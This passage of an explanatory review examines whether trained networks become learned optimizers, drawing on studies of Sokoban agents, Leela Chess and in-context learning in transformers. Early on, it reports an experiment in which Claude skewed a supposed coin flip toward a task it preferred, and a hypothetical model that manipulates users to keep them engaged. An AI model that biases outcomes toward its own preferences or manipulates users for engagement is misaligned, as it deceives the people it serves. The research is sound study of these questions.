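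This objection doesn't rule out planning ahead. In a transformer, later predictions can use the results of earlier computations, so training also adjusts those computations to help with later tokens. For example, a language model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is very likely "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports informal experiments that blocked the part of the training signal that adjusts earlier computations for later tokens. Models with 117 million parameters performed almost as well without it, but the loss in performance grew with model size, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers published no figures and described the experiments as preliminary. If the result holds, larger models prepare more for later predictions, which is still different from trying to make the future easier to predict.

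Training on prediction doesn't reward a model for having its own objective, but it doesn't penalize the model for it either, because the loss depends only on how well the model predicts. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that calling a model a next-token predictor confuses its training objective with what it has learned. A separate objective is therefore possible, but showing that it is likely requires a further argument, such as that training has a strong bias toward compact optimizers.

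The objection about steering becomes weaker when developers go beyond prediction. Once models train on text that they or their predecessors wrote, their outputs are no longer independent of their training data. Developers also usually follow pre-training, the initial training on existing text, with post-training to make the model's responses more helpful. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for text it produces, so training can favour outputs for their effects. Marks and colleagues imagine a model rewarded for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch between characters whenever a user seems bored, and so pursue engagement even if none of the characters wanted it.

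Researchers at Anthropic suspect that post-training mostly reuses the characters a model learned to simulate in pre-training, because that is a simple way to produce the desired responses. On this view, an assistant such as Claude is one of these characters, and its goals belong to that character. But they leave open whether post-training also gives the model itself goals beyond producing plausible text.

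Marks and colleagues tested whether an assistant's preferences show up when the model is not speaking as the assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin to choose between a task Claude likes, such as a question about dice, and one it dislikes, such as planning a mass poisoning. The model had to continue the user's message, including the result of the flip. In the dice example, it wrote the result that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it systematically favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the version that had only been pre-trained typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

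The model may have acquired a preference that operates outside the assistant's character, or the character's traits may have come to affect how it predicts the user. Marks and colleagues do not think their evidence settles which of the explanations like these is right. They also found that when a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and continued the file, much as a purely predictive model would.

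## Experiments on agents trained to solve Sokoban puzzles

Training on existing text rewards search only indirectly, but some puzzles are very hard to solve without looking ahead. In the computer game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if the box then blocks the way to another target.

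Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle. No known method solves every large level quickly. The levels in these experiments are small, with four boxes, four targets and 8 × 8 squares to move in, but even an empty board of that size allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player. The walls and targets also change from level to level. If training on varied tasks that need planning produces search, it should therefore do so in Sokoban.

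### A network with no built-in planner

Researchers had usually built agents for such puzzles with a planning algorithm, or a network structure that mimics one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether reinforcement learning could produce planning without either. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory with the same layout as the board. The version that most later work examines has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it, using the same parameters everywhere on the board. The network runs through the three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine sequential steps, and its memory carries over to the next move.

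The network learned from a reward of 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new levels, learn from fairly little data and do better when given more time to compute before acting. They compared the DRC with other general-purpose networks and with three networks with some built-in structure for planning. I2A simulates possible futures, ATreeC is shaped like a search tree, and VIN imitates a standard planning algorithm.

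| Network | Structure for planning | New levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | No | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (many layers, no memory) | No | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM (memory without a grid layout) | No | 5% | 74% |
| I2A | Yes | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Yes | 12% | 56% |

The DRC also did nearly as well on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. To test the effect of extra computation, the researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The DRC then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. The board did not change during those steps, so the improvement must have come from the extra computation. A simpler LSTM did not improve.

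A search that improves with time would be expected to produce this result. But heuristics could also produce it if they need several steps to pass information across the board, so the behaviour alone does not show how the network works.

### Reading the plan from memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a DRC. They trained it for 250 million transitions, each consisting of one action and its result. It then solved 97.3% of new levels from the same set as its training levels. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

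The researchers guessed that the network might keep its plan as a map that records two things about each square. The first is whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which direction. The second is whether the player will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers trained small linear probes to predict each one from only the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for one square.

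They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 if a probe finds every instance of a value without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. Averaged over the five values, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the player's steps and 0.87 to 0.93 for the box pushes, depending on the layer. Baseline probes that were given only the contents of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25.

That baseline is easy to beat, since the contents of one square give very little information about where a box will go. Probes given a 3 × 3 patch of the board scored higher, at about 0.46 and 0.52, but still far below probes on the network's memory. Enlarging the patch of memory to 3 × 3 helped much less, which suggests that the network stores the information for each square at the matching position in memory.

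The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Probes for the action the player would take a given number of steps later did only slightly better than their baseline, even though they took a whole layer as input. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves.

When Bush and colleagues drew the arrows at successive moments, they saw routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. Several routes often grew at the same time. Building a route from both ends is efficient because each side has to cover only part of the distance.

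### One puzzle and its revised plan

In one set of levels, the player starts next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the entrance to a corridor. Another box and target are at the far end of the corridor. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point immediately, but it blocks the corridor and makes the level impossible to finish. To finish, the player has to push the first box aside and enter the corridor.

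Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps in a level of this kind, with a corridor of 14 squares, and tracked the network's plan. At first, the arrows showed the player stepping up and pushing the box onto the target. Meanwhile, a path for the player was growing backward along the corridor from the box at the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box to the right and entering the corridor. The network solved this level after the five extra steps but failed it without them.

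The network needed more thinking time for longer corridors. It could solve at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without extra steps, but needed three extra steps to do the same with 14-square corridors. Extending a path backward a few squares at a time would produce this pattern, but using a fixed rule to recognise blocked corridors probably would not.

The plan also changed when two boxes were heading for the same target. In one level, the upper-left box could reach only the leftmost target, but the plan at first sent both it and the lower-left box there. Within a few passes through the network, the plan sent the lower-left box to a different target. Such cases suggest that the network accounts for what a push would make impossible. They are individual examples from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the network revises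 a plan successfully.

### Changing the plan and watching the player

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which a box could reach its target by a short or a long path. By default, the network took the short path.

At every step, the researchers added the activation pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added one arrow at the start of the long route until the player had followed it. As a control, they repeated this with random patterns of similar size. An edit counted as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

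| Layer edited | Player's path: patterns from probes | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: patterns from probes | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often in most columns, and their results varied widely, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. But the patterns from the probes did better in every case. They also covered only the first square of the long way, and the network worked out the rest. The arrows therefore seem to help build the plan, not just record decisions made elsewhere.

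Edits could also replace thinking time. Without extra thinking steps, the network solved none of 200 levels similar to the corridor puzzle. Adding an arrow at the corridor entrance, as if the path had already grown back that far, let it solve levels it had failed.

The plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million transitions for the first 50 million. The more accurately the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps of thinking time. This is what we would expect if the network uses the thinking time to improve its plan.

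### Having a plan without searching for it

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines plans and search separately, because an agent can have a plan without having compared it with any others. A plan is a sequence of future actions, while search requires comparing several plans, which may be partial.

They trained a DRC for about 2 billion steps, eight times as long as Bush and colleagues did, and studied it on standard hard levels as well as hand-built ones. A probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Outside the hand-built levels, editing the plan was less reliable. When the researchers tried to redirect a box, they succeeded 49% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously ruining the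 level. After they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. They suspected that some edits failed because they changed the plan at only one square, while the rest of the memory still contradicted the change.

The same study found that the network had learned to give itself extra thinking time. Sometimes the player walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lost it points. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage, and the plan improved about 60% faster during them than at other times. Forcing the player to wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, those networks replaced much of the circling with standing still.

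Most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million steps, the benefit plateaued on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, while the network's overall success rate kept rising. Taufeeque and colleagues speculated that the network had learned better heuristics for when to think. If so, training first produced planning and then reduced the network's need for extra planning time on medium levels.

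They found much less evidence of search. They could not find a number in the network representing each plan's value, or evidence that it held two complete plans at once. The levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which A*, the hand-written search algorithm, had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their sense and may instead refine a single plan with heuristics.

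### How the parameters build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised that account in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, after inspecting all 96 of the same network's channels. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of these numbers mapped across the whole board. They identified 59 as "path channels", which hold the plan. Twenty of these each represent one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction.

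To check this, they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, which explains part of the difference, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%.

Routes grow through the parameters that connect these channels. Suppose a box is on the first square of a row and a target is on the fifth. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network marks "push right" on the first square, because a box is there, and on the fourth, because a push from there reaches the target. Groups of parameters that the researchers call plan extension kernels then copy the marks to neighbouring squares, forward from the box and backward from the target. The second and third squares now have marks too, and the route is complete.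 Other kernels let a route turn, but they are weaker, so the network tends to extend a route straight ahead while it can.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing into them. If a route reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative value back along it and erase its last few steps, so a different route can develop. This serves the same purpose as backtracking in an ordinary search program.

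If two routes for the same box both remain active, their directions suppress each other on the square where the routes split, until only the stronger one is active. In a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, both were active at first, but one had suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the parameters behind this competition, both routes stayed active. The network can therefore represent competing partial plans and select one, which the 2024 study could not show.

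The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and long routes tended to fade. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong. They also found the same kernels and the same competition between routes in four more networks they had trained from different random starting values.

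### What the network selects for

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the 2025 analysis that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They say a route's strength works roughly like an estimate of its value. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, and the competition between routes favours the stronger one.

These internal values differ from the training reward. The player loses 0.1 points for each step in their version of the game, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. The network still tends to choose short routes, because a short route usually connects a box to a target before a longer one does. The researchers used this to make the player take the longer of two routes.

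Two of Bush and colleagues' experiments fit this account. In the first, they removed a wall during a level to open up a shorter route for a box. In two of the five levels they show, the network kept the longer route it had already completed. In the second, they gave the network levels with no player, where it could not earn reward, and it still drew routes from boxes to targets. The network's criterion therefore seems to be an unobstructed connection between a box and a target, which was a good way to earn reward during training.

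The network probably counts as a learned optimizer, though a modest one, by the 2019 definition of Hubinger and colleagues. It generates alternatives, removes those that fail and selects among the rest. It is less clear that it represents an objective explicitly. The preference for connected routes is spread across the kernels, and the preference for short ones results only from which route connects first. No one has shown that the network compares complete solutions for all four boxes, so a reader who requires a separate score for each complete plan could reasonably say that it does not meet the definition. It fits other definitions more easily. In Demski's terms it is a controller with some selection inside it, and in Millidge's it does at least some direct optimization, since it works out a new plan for every level and improves the plan when it has more time.

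### How far the architecture and the game helped

Guez and colleagues describe the DRC's built-in tendencies as weak, but these tendencies suit Sokoban unusually well. The DRC's memory has a place for every square, and a push affects only nearby squares. The DRC also uses the same parameters at every square, so the network has to learn only once how to extend a route by one square. Recurrence helps in the same way. The LSTM, whose memory isn't laid out like the board, solved far fewer levels.

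Sokoban also has features that make search easier to learn. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and boxes and targets are obvious starting points for a route. On easy levels, even a partial search is useful, since a route of two or three squares can earn a point. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse on their own training levels than networks trained on many more levels did on theirs. They suggest that a large set provides a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones. This may be why gradient descent could build a search in small steps here, whereas transformers often failed to learn to search large maps.

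Bush and colleagues also found similar plans in networks with other architectures, including a DRC with nine layers that runs once per move and one with a single layer that runs nine times. The nine-layer network solved 94.2% of new levels and the single-layer one 84.9%, after less training than the main network. They also found plans in a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Its plan for the boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block and its plan for the player up to about the sixteenth, as if it first planned where the boxes should go and then how the player should move. Editing these plans changed its behaviour as well. So planning in Sokoban does not depend on memory between moves, although all these networks process the board as a grid.

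Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase the player. Probes detected little of the player's path over the rest of the game. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better and showed paths leading toward pills, or toward ghosts when the player could eat them. The network often changed large parts of these plans and seemed to represent several at once. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they report no experiments in which they edited the plans in this game, so it is unclear whether the plans guide the player's moves.

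## Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers built the Sokoban agents to study planning, and most of those agents run the same layers repeatedly. Developers built the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to win games. Its recent networks are transformers that compute each move in a single forward pass, without repeating any layers. If such a network looks ahead, training must have produced a form of look-ahead that fits into a small, fixed number of steps.

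The studies below mostly switch off Leela's hand-written tree search and examine the network's policy, which assigns a probability to every legal move. The version they examine most has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the board's 64 squares is one token, and 24 attention heads in every layer move information between squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only its activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

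### Trained to predict a search

Leela's policy, like AlphaGo Zero's, learns to match the share of visits that a Monte Carlo tree search, guided by an earlier network, gave each move. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe it, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√T / (1 + N).

Q is the average result so far of the positions explored after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, T is the total number of visits to all moves available from the same position, and c controls how much the search explores.

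Suppose the network gives 95% to a quiet move and 5% to a sacrifice, the only two moves available. Suppose also that c is 2, the quiet move's average result is 0.2, and an untried move counts as 0. The search visits the quiet move 30 times before it tries the sacrifice. If the sacrifice forces checkmate, its average result climbs toward 1 and it receives most of the later visits. The next network then learns to give the sacrifice a high probability before any search.

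This training target makes look-ahead more likely in Leela than in many other networks, because Leela has to predict the output of an optimizer, as in the third premise of the argument, and this optimizer looks ahead. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weaker evidence about networks trained only on wins and losses. However, the target contains only the share of search visits for each first move, not the continuations that the search explored. If the network represents later moves, it did not simply copy them from the target.

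### How well networks play without a search program

The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained played at grandmaster level against people on Lichess, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. They suggest several explanations for the gap: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, people resign lost games that programs would play on, and programs punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids calling such networks grandmasters because the ratings behind that label come from online blitz games or tournaments between programs.

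The transformer also had some help from Stockfish. It scored a forced mate in three and a forced mate in five the same, as certain wins, and had no record of which it had been pursuing on the previous move. It therefore sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, when its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm the scores and choose among the moves.

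Newer networks are stronger. *Chessformer* reports that a Leela network with 191 million parameters scored 2374 in a tournament when it picked moves directly, and 2466 when a program tried each legal move and chose the one that led to the position the network rated best. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2299 on the same scale. The new network still scored well below the 2858 that an older Leela network reached with search in the earlier tournament.

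Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, since a deeper network might be able to run a longer search. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If the network used every extra layer to search further, one might expect accuracy to keep rising, but the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which could have cancelled out the gain. Determining whether a network looks ahead requires examining its activations.

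### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's policy network. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove those that simple heuristics might solve. They kept a puzzle if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the winning side's moves and the weak network gave each of them 10% or less. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

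In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. A heuristic that only counted pieces would reject the first move, because it gives away a knight.

To find where the network stores the information it needs, Jenner and colleagues changed the board slightly so that the network no longer favoured the right move. They ran the network on both boards, then copied its activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, that square held information the network was using. To test for more than simple heuristics, they chose changes that barely affected the weak network.

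In the knight puzzle, the input was changed only on h6, on the same file as h4. In the early layers, copying the activations for h6 had the largest effect, as expected. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In the late layers, it came from g6, where the knight lands and where the network reads the score for the knight's move.

The same pattern appeared on average across all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect by the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, copying the activations for the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target square. These effects averaged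 0.55, enough to reduce 50% only to 37%.

### From the third move back to the first

Look-ahead can affect the choice of the first move only if information about the third move reaches the first move's target square. One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it there. The head has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares, and each entry determines how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, this is the entry from h4 to g6.

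Setting that entry to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

A further experiment makes it less likely that these results come from a heuristic that recognises a familiar mating pattern and happens to store the result on h4. Many of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece (22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks). When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from moving information out of the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for other pieces. This lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third move. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece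 could do from a square it has not yet reached.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the first move's target square. Using activations after layer 12, the probe was right in 92% of puzzles it had not been trained on. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters were right in only 15%.

These results apply to an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures the piece the player has just moved, compared with 47% before the selection. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the entry from the third move's square to the first move's square no longer mattered more than the rest of the head. The researchers expect Leela to use heuristics in many simpler positions, as people do, and do not claim that it always looks ahead.

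### Looking ahead along one line or several

Looking ahead means working out what would follow a move. Search also requires comparing alternatives, which in chess usually involves looking ahead along more than one line. A player who thinks of one sacrifice, sees that it leads to mate and plays it has looked ahead without searching. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead along the best line in the network but did not test whether the network compared that line with other lines.

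In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied longer and alternative sequences of moves in the same network. Probes could find the target square of the fifth move and, much less accurately, that of the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. Changing the activations for the fifth move's target square also affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle.

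The attention head found by Jenner and colleagues carried information back from the fifth move as well as the third. It responded most strongly when the opponent replied on the square where the player had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, whether this sequence came at the start of the line or later. Reusing one mechanism at different depths is more like running an algorithm than applying a separate rule for each depth. But the network also seems to have more specialised parts. This head mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another was more active in lines that did not.

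To look for evidence of search, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves. The network gave each of these moves a probability of about one half. When Cruz disrupted the information on the third move's target square in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The network therefore uses information about later moves in both lines.

The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so damage to one line can raise the probability of the other even if the network never compares them directly. But a search can also work without direct comparison, by scoring each candidate separately and choosing the highest-scoring one. Cruz found that when two lines both had the pattern the head responds to, the head carried information back independently for each.

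*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also found separate computations for different moves in BT4, a newer Leela network. For each of the network's two most probable moves, the researchers identified the 100 features (recurring patterns of activation) that most influenced it. On average, the two sets shared 7% of their combined features, and less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. This fits a search that evaluates several first moves in parallel, although separate heuristics for different moves could also explain the small overlap.

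There is less evidence that the network considers alternative moves further along a line of play. A chess search program considers several replies to each move, because a plan that works against one reply may fail against another. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with an obvious reply. Neither they nor Cruz found that the target square of the opponent's reply had much direct effect when it differed from the player's target squares. Probes could find these squares, so the network has information about the replies, but nobody has shown that it compares different replies. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

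BT4's accuracy also declines as the solution gets longer. Without a search program, it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0% of mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. Look-ahead that is weaker for more distant moves would produce this decline, but longer mates are probably also harder to recognise with heuristics.

### Solutions lost in the final layers

A network can find the right move internally and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues discovered this by checking which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the normal output stage. The resulting players became stronger with depth, but mostly near the end. Their tournament ratings were about 1,000 after the first six layers, 1,670 just before the final layer and 2,268 after it.

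In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They selected 8,648 of them using nearly the same conditions as the earlier study. They also required the full network to favour the rest of the winning line after the first move was played. About 45.6% of the selected puzzles ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those were mates in two.

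The researchers then repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles, and look-ahead still seemed to be working. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the probability of the right move. A probe identified that square in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, removing the entry that carries information from the third move to the first had a larger effect than removing all the other entries in that head.

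The right move in most forgotten puzzles began a line with a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play. They used the hand-written formulas of an old version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves affected king safety and threats. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while the last few put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

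To test this explanation, researchers added a fixed pattern to the activations just before the final layer, which reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. The network then chose the right solution in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Random patterns helped much less.

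With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that it had not previously solved at any layer. Puzzles often reward attacking play, so a generally more aggressive network could get some right without using look-ahead. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the 71.7% is not necessarily the share of puzzles in which the network had calculated the whole solution and then rejected it. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified exactly how the network implements this preference.

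They also considered whether the training targets had favoured the safer moves. They ran the search used to produce those targets on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The targets would therefore have favoured the solution, so the network was failing by the standard of its own training. Such positions are probably rare or absent in the training games, where playing safely usually works. Removing the final layer would be a poor remedy, because it makes the network much stronger overall.

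*Beyond Search-Imitation* suggests that further training can correct some of these errors. In 71% of the puzzles that a newer Leela network failed, the right move was its second choice. The researchers trained the network further by having it play itself without search and rewarding it based on the results. After about two thousand training steps, its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. Training on puzzles alone raised puzzle accuracy more but reduced playing strength by roughly 260 Elo points.

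### Whether Leela's network is an optimizer

Leela's network does some of what the 2019 definition requires. It represents several possible moves, looks ahead along at least some of them and selects one. Its criterion for selecting is harder to identify. A natural candidate is the chance of winning, which the network estimates with a separate output called the value head. Sandmann and colleagues compared the value head's estimates for the positions after the right move and after the network's chosen move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimated chance of winning was higher after the right move.

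The value head's estimates come from running the network again on each resulting position, so the policy did not have them when it selected a move. Even so, the policy was clearly not selecting the move with the best estimated result. It seems to combine the results of look-ahead with other tendencies, including one toward safe moves. This resembles Hobbhahn's comparison with a grandmaster who has one second to move.

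One could instead treat the whole mixture as the network's objective. On that view, Leela's network is an optimizer whose objective gives somewhat more weight to safety than its training target does. The experiments don't rule this out, but nobody has found a place where the network combines these considerations into an explicit score for a whole line of play. Demski's description of a controller that contains some selection seems to fit the evidence better than the idea of a single search with a single objective.

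The forgotten puzzles show that finding look-ahead inside the network is not enough to predict its moves, because it may not act on the results. For the same reason, a bad move does not show that the network failed to find a better one. Adding an external search can also change which of the network's computations matter. Sandmann and colleagues found that the complete engine recovered the forgotten solutions when it had enough time to search, although the final layer's preference for other moves delayed this.

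Leela's networks learn from a search program, but Maia-3, a chess transformer introduced in *Chessformer*, learns to predict the moves of human players at a chosen rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper attention layers when it imitates stronger players, and compares this with evidence that people plan further ahead as they become more expert. Maia-3 may be looking further ahead to predict stronger players' moves, but it could also be using the deeper layers to judge positions more accurately.

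## Sequence models that fit data as they read it

A network might search for good moves in Sokoban or chess, but it can also search for a rule that fits the data in its input. Suppose a language model reads "cheval: horse, chien: dog, chat:" and continues with "cat". It has learned the task from two examples without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. If the model does this by reducing its error on the examples step by step, training has produced an optimizer that runs while the model reads.

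Training can reward models that fit data as they read it, because gradient descent does not adjust the parameters while the model reads a prompt. The model has to work out anything specific to the prompt in its activations.

The French example is weak evidence of learning. The model already learned French during training, and the examples may only indicate that the task is translation. So researchers often train small transformers on made-up numbers, with a new rule in every sequence. Most use linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this removes the meaning of words from the problem and leaves a task whose best solutions statisticians already know.

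### One gradient step in one layer

Suppose the input contains n examples, each with an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ. A linear rule with weights w predicts w·xᵢ, and its error on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with

w − (η/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

If w starts at zero, the terms w·xᵢ vanish and the new weights are (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

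(η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

A transformer's attention layer can compute this sum directly. For each position in the input, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores one position's query against each of the other positions' keys by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. It then multiplies each position's value by that position's score and adds these up. If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ, the layer computes Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x), and its output parameters can supply the factor η/n.

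With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 gives 6, which is correct because both examples follow the rule y = 2x.

The match is exact only for linear attention, which uses the scores as they are. Ordinary transformers apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In this example the weights would be about 0.05 and 0.95. The prediction would be 3.9, and no choice of weights could bring it to 6, because a weighted average of 2 and 4 always lies between them.

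The learning rate must also suit the data. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, a step with η = 0.4 gives a prediction of 12. A layer with a fixed learning rate can therefore do well only on inputs of about the size it was trained on.

### What training found

This derivation shows that a layer can perform a gradient step. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues tested whether training produces such a layer. They wrote down suitable parameters by hand, then trained a layer of linear attention from random starting values. Each training task was used only once and had ten examples, with ten input numbers per example, that followed a new random linear rule.

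The trained layer agreed almost perfectly with the hand-built one on 10,000 new tasks. The researchers compared the two layers' predictions and how those predictions changed when the new input changed. For a linear rule, the second comparison shows the weights that the layer has in effect learned from the examples.

Different algorithms can give the same answers, so the researchers also compared the parameters. After they corrected for a difference in scale, the trained parameters matched the hand-built ones closely enough that averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss. The trained and hand-built layers also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training, as expected if both used the same fixed learning rate. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly with a smaller step, its error fell just as it does in repeated gradient descent.

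Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain most of the difference with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every layer. Plain gradient descent is slow when the error changes steeply in one direction and gently in another, because a learning rate small enough for the steep direction makes little progress in the gentle one. GD++ shrinks the steep directions more. In a simple case where the steepness differs tenfold, one such transformation can reduce the difference to less than threefold, which allows larger steps. The evidence was less direct for five-layer networks, because averaging trained and hand-built parameters no longer preserved the loss.

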